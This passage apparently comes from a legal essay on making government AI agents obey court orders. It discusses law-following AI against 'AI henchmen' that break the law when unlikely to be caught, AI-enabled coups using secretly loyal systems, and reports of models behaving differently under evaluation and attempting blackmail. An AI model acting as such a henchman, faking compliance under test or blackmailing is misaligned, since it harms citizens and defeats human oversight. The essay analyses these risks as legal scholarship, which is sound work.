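*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls part of this problem the "legal attribution gap". Existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person. For court orders, a simpler version might be enough, in which each agency names an official for each AI system who receives any order affecting that system and has the power to stop it. A judge could then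 show that a specific person had notice of the order.

The law could also make the AI system itself answerable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to Spanish investment funds, which people can sue and regulators can fine even though the funds are not legal persons. A court could similarly collect a fine from money set aside for an AI agent, such as its computing budget. This might work for a company's agent, but a federal agency would be setting aside public money, so the fine would probably meet the same resistance on appeal as other fines on agencies. Hernandez Delgado also suggests withdrawing a system's licence to run, which would hurt an agency more than a fine.

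The developer might also be liable if it knew of the order and kept running the model for the agency. It could then be in the same position as an airline that knowingly helps fly a prisoner away. The developer might reply that its contract left it no way to stop the agency.

### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of loyal AI agent. A "law-following AI" serves its principal (the person or body it works for) but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only to avoid penalties, and breaks it when the principal stands to gain and is unlikely to get caught. Some human officials think the same way, but the threat of prison or a lawsuit restrains them.

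In the article's example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the statute covers only a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state is assumed to have very strong immunity. He would have a stronger case if he could prove that a human superior had told the agent to do it, but he would need the agent's records to prove this.

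Because punishment afterwards would be so unreliable, O'Keefe and colleagues want government agencies to show that an AI agent reliably follows a core body of law, including the Constitution and the main criminal statutes, before using it in a role with great potential for abuse, such as in prisons, policing, intelligence or the military. They compare this test to the rules that bar certain lawbreakers from the FBI and the armed forces. The law would impose duties directly on the agent without giving it rights. They also suggest letting victims sue the government for harm done by AI henchmen, and letting courts set aside directives that henchmen issue.

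A simpler answer would be to keep AI agents out of government. The article takes no firm position on this but gives reasons to doubt it. Citizens would lose the benefits of a more efficient government, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign competitors might use AI agents anyway.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal, often critically, in Cambridge in August 2025. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. They disagreed more about private companies, which some thought ordinary liability could control.

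### The argument from many hands

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats to carry out orders, and some may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" an important safeguard against tyranny, and fear that AI henchmen would remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warning that a small group could seize power by using AI to replace the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. They also worry about AI systems secretly built to serve one person while appearing to serve the government.

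The history of court orders supports this argument only in part, because defying a single order takes far fewer people than a coup. Nixon needed only Robert Bork to fire Cox, and Lincoln needed only one deputy marshal not to deliver a court's order, so software would have made little difference to either president.

The safeguard is stronger when a policy depends on thousands of people, as the immigration arrests in Minnesota did, or on people who want it to fail, like the steel company presidents who ran their own mills for Truman. AI agents would weaken it most in those cases. A thousand officers will read an order in different ways, and a few may object, whereas copies of one model are likely to respond much alike. If they were designed to obey courts, nearly all of them would, but anyone able to change the design could reverse that in every copy at once.

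### How a system would read an order

A human official who suspects that an instruction is illegal can decide at the time whether to ask a lawyer, wait or refuse. Somebody has to choose in advance how an AI agent will handle such an instruction. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice open, but they find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide than to rely on its own legal reasoning, which might lead it to conclusions that no court would accept. The prediction would have to ignore improper ways of affecting the outcome, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

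Predicting court rulings works less well for injunctions than for statutes. Suppose an AI agent correctly predicts that the Supreme Court will overturn a release order in three weeks. Under the rule in *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, the order still binds the prison until then. The agent should therefore predict whether a court would treat keeping the prisoner as disobedience, not whether the order will survive appeal. Otherwise, every weak order would become optional. Once a court vacates the order, the agent can stop following it, but that would not excuse any earlier disobedience.

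Predicting how a court will read an ambiguous order is even harder. Appeals judges disagreed about what Judge James Boasberg had forbidden on 15 March 2025, so the best prediction would have depended on which judges heard the case.

The workshop participants asked whether a law-following agent should follow the words of a law, as a textualist does, or consider the law's purpose, as a purposivist does. In March 2025, a textualist agent might have read only the written order and let the men off the planes in El Salvador, while a purposivist agent with a record of the hearing would probably have kept them aboard.

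Hernandez Delgado sees a problem whether an agent follows the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may do the closest thing to the forbidden act that the wording allows and so defeat the law's purpose, which in the case of a court order would be evasion. One that follows the spirit has to make moral and social judgments, although the proposal was meant to avoid controversy over an AI system's values. The objection is weaker for injunctions than for statutes, because a judge can often answer a question on a Saturday night and Congress can't. An agent could therefore pause and have the government's lawyers ask the judge. Its designers might have it do so only when an order can reasonably be read to forbid something irreversible.

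### The president, the courts and the developer

The president, usually through the Justice Department, can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require agencies to use AI agents that would sometimes reject those interpretations. If William Baude is right that a president must obey court judgments, a statute requiring AI agents to obey them would not take away anything the president is entitled to. The Supreme Court held in Amos Kendall's case that Congress can give executive officers duties that the president may not tell them to ignore.

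A statute that also made agents follow the courts' opinions would go much further, because it would end nonacquiescence. An AI agent designed to predict court decisions would have started giving ICE detainees bond hearings once hundreds of judges had rejected the agency's reading of the law, without waiting for each detainee to sue. Many detainees would have been better off, but the government would have lost its usual chance to keep contesting the question.

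It could also give individual judges too much power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one trial judge changing how every law-following agent interprets the law, which would spread that judge's mistakes across the country. They suggest that panels of randomly chosen trial judges should hear these disputes first. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) raises a related concern that legal doctrine may become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on legal work.

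Critics also ask whether refusals would shift power from elected officials to the companies that build the models. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that refusals should be based on the law, since legislatures enact laws and courts settle disputes about them, whereas few people chose the values of AI companies' staff. As an example of company values going wrong, they cite Google's image generator, which in 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse.

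This answer is incomplete because somebody has to turn the law into training and tests, and the developer usually does much of that work. A company that trained a model to recognise "unlawful" orders would have great influence over cases that no court had decided. It would have much less influence if the rule covered only court orders in force, since a judge would have written the order and another judge could correct it.

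Nobody can yet guarantee that such training would last. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI agents will not reliably follow the law by default. Hernandez Delgado fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once supervision weakens. She cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they appeared to be under evaluation, and others in which agents attempted blackmail despite explicit prohibitions. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company built and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July. An agency would therefore need both to test agents before deployment and to monitor them in use.

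### What developers' rules say

Several leading companies already instruct their models to follow the law. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, comes closest to the argument from many hands. The January 2026 version asks Claude to see itself as one of the hands that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Its criteria for legitimacy are how people acquire or use power, whether they remain subject to meaningful checks, and how openly they act.

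A president who ignored a court's judgment would probably do badly on those tests. But Claude's constitution has no procedure for reading an injunction or deciding whom it binds. Under the constitution, Claude may object and decline to take part, but for now it must rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Claude could therefore refuse as Richardson did, but could not make a disclosure like Reuveni's. The constitution does not cover every specialised model, so a model built for the government might follow different rules.

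The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, tells models not to take illegal actions. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from the organisation or person using the model, so an agency could not cancel the ban on illegal actions simply by telling the model to ignore it. Like the constitution, it does not settle what a model should do when the government and a judge disagree about what an order means. Both documents are company policies, which the companies can rewrite.

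### What the government requires

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The AI systems they adopt must follow "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance", and must not carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting those obligations. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It does not mention court orders, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

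The memorandum is much more specific about developers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Withdrawing a deployed model is the closest a developer can come to resigning, but The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not do this on its own.

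The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that many people saw the contract rule as a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration told agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued. The memorandum limits a company's power to interfere, which serves much the same aim, though it does not use the words "any lawful use".

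A contract that allows any lawful use does not allow an agency to violate an injunction, but the agency's lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had legal advice before she approved the handover in El Salvador, and that advice would probably have satisfied such a contract. The Pentagon reasonably objects that nobody elected a software company to decide which military operations are legal. A duty to obey court orders avoids most of that objection because a court would decide.

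The memorandum could be read to require a model that refuses to violate an injunction, because it demands that models operate in accordance with the law. But an official might say that the developer had built in a way to prevent the government from using the model, which the memorandum forbids. Agencies could avoid this conflict by approving the refusal rule when they buy the model, though a later administration could withdraw that approval.

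Outside readers disagree about the memorandum's direction. EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, says it gives only lip service to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, cites it as one of two directives that show a more cautious approach. EPIC has the better case on court orders, because the memorandum restricts companies in detail but leaves the government to supervise itself.

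### The flights of 15 March 2025 with AI agents

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security had used three AI agents for the flights to El Salvador. One prepares the passenger lists, one clears planes for take-off, and one authorises officers to hand over the passengers. All three can read court dockets and messages from government lawyers. Noem, her legal advisers, the pilots and the guards are still human.

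| Washington time | What the agents could learn | Where they could pause | What they could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.40 a.m. | A written order protects five men | Take the five off the passenger lists | Confirm to the lawyers that the men are staying |
| 5.22 to 5.45 p.m. | The hearing is in recess, and no order protects the others | Hold both planes, if the design treats a pending hearing as a reason to wait | Give the government's lawyer the take-off times |
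| 6.45 to 6.48 p.m. | Boasberg gives a spoken order, and Reuveni emails its contents | Put a hold on the handover | Say where both planes are |
| 7.25 to 7.36 p.m. | The written order appears on the docket | Check everyone on the third plane before take-off | List the legal basis for each removal |
| Evening, in Honduras | Reuveni's emails conflict with Noem's instruction | Keep the men aboard while lawyers ask the judge | Tell the lawyers in court about the conflict |
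| After midnight | The planes are in El Salvador, with no clarification from the judge | Withhold authorisation for the handover | Preserve a log of who approved it |

The morning order would have been the easiest for an AI system to follow. Even then, the lawyers would have had to supply names, because the court papers identify the lead plaintiff only as J.G.G. The third plane would also have been easy, because an AI agent could have checked in seconds whether every passenger had an ordinary deportation order.

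During the recess, no order yet protected the other men, so a law-following agent would have had no clear reason to stop the planes. It could have helped more by reporting the take-off times. An agent with the flight schedule could have answered Boasberg's question about planned deportations before the first plane left, but only if Homeland Security had given the government's lawyer, Drew Ensign, access to the agent. The same officials who kept their lawyers uninformed in 2025 would have decided whether to give him that access.

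An agent that read only the docket would have learned of the judge's order forty minutes late, when the written version appeared at 7.25 p.m. That version barred "removing" people and did not mention planes. Designers would therefore need to decide how much weight an agent should give an email from a government lawyer who had heard the judge. Reuveni's emails were clear, and an agent that treated them as notice of the order would have put the handover on hold while the men were still in American custody.

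When Noem gave the instruction to go ahead, an agent built for obedience would have released the hold. An agent that refused could have kept the men aboard only as long as the officers on the planes waited for its approval, and Noem could have told them to proceed without it. The refusal might have delayed the officers by a few minutes, or by several hours if they had wanted a reason to stop. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the agent could not have written to Boasberg on its own, so he would have learned about the dispute only if a lawyer had told him.

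The log might have mattered most. The government took eight months to name Noem as the person responsible, and it still claims that the advice she received is privileged. A log showing who lifted the hold, when, and after which warnings would not reveal that advice. The government could claim that the log was a state secret, but it would find it harder to say that nobody could tell who had made the decision.

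### Checking every removal

Software could prevent many unintentional violations, such as the missed orders in New Jersey and the Maryland deportations that ICE's own records should have stopped. A program could compare every passenger list and transfer with current court orders and block the printing of a boarding document if it found a match. This would not require an advanced AI agent, except perhaps to read the orders, since judges word them differently. Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system that would check each act against the court decisions in force at that moment.

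Such a check would have helped with forbidden transfers and deportations, late releases and missed filing deadlines, which account for most of the violations researchers have counted. It would also have alerted the officers on the 29 March 2025 flight, who reportedly never received the judge's order. It would not have prevented the Colorado rearrests, because the officials there knew about the release orders and thought they were complying.

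The program could still miss a spoken or sealed order, or confuse two people with the same name. A clerk who misreads an order usually affects one detainee, but a faulty rule in the software could affect everyone it covers. When a case is unclear, the program should therefore stop the removal and send the case to a person, because a mistaken delay wastes a seat on a plane, while a wrong deportation may be impossible to reverse.

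The Cambridge workshop also discussed whether automatic compliance might make the law too strict, because legislators do not expect perfect enforcement of every rule. That concern carries little weight when a judge has given a particular agency an order about a particular prisoner. The agency must obey the order anyway, and can ask for more time if necessary.

The check would also make deliberate disobedience easier to prove. An official who wanted to deport someone despite a court order would have to override a warning under his own name, so he could not plausibly tell a judge later that he hadn't known about the order. An agency that relied on that excuse would have a good reason not to install the program.
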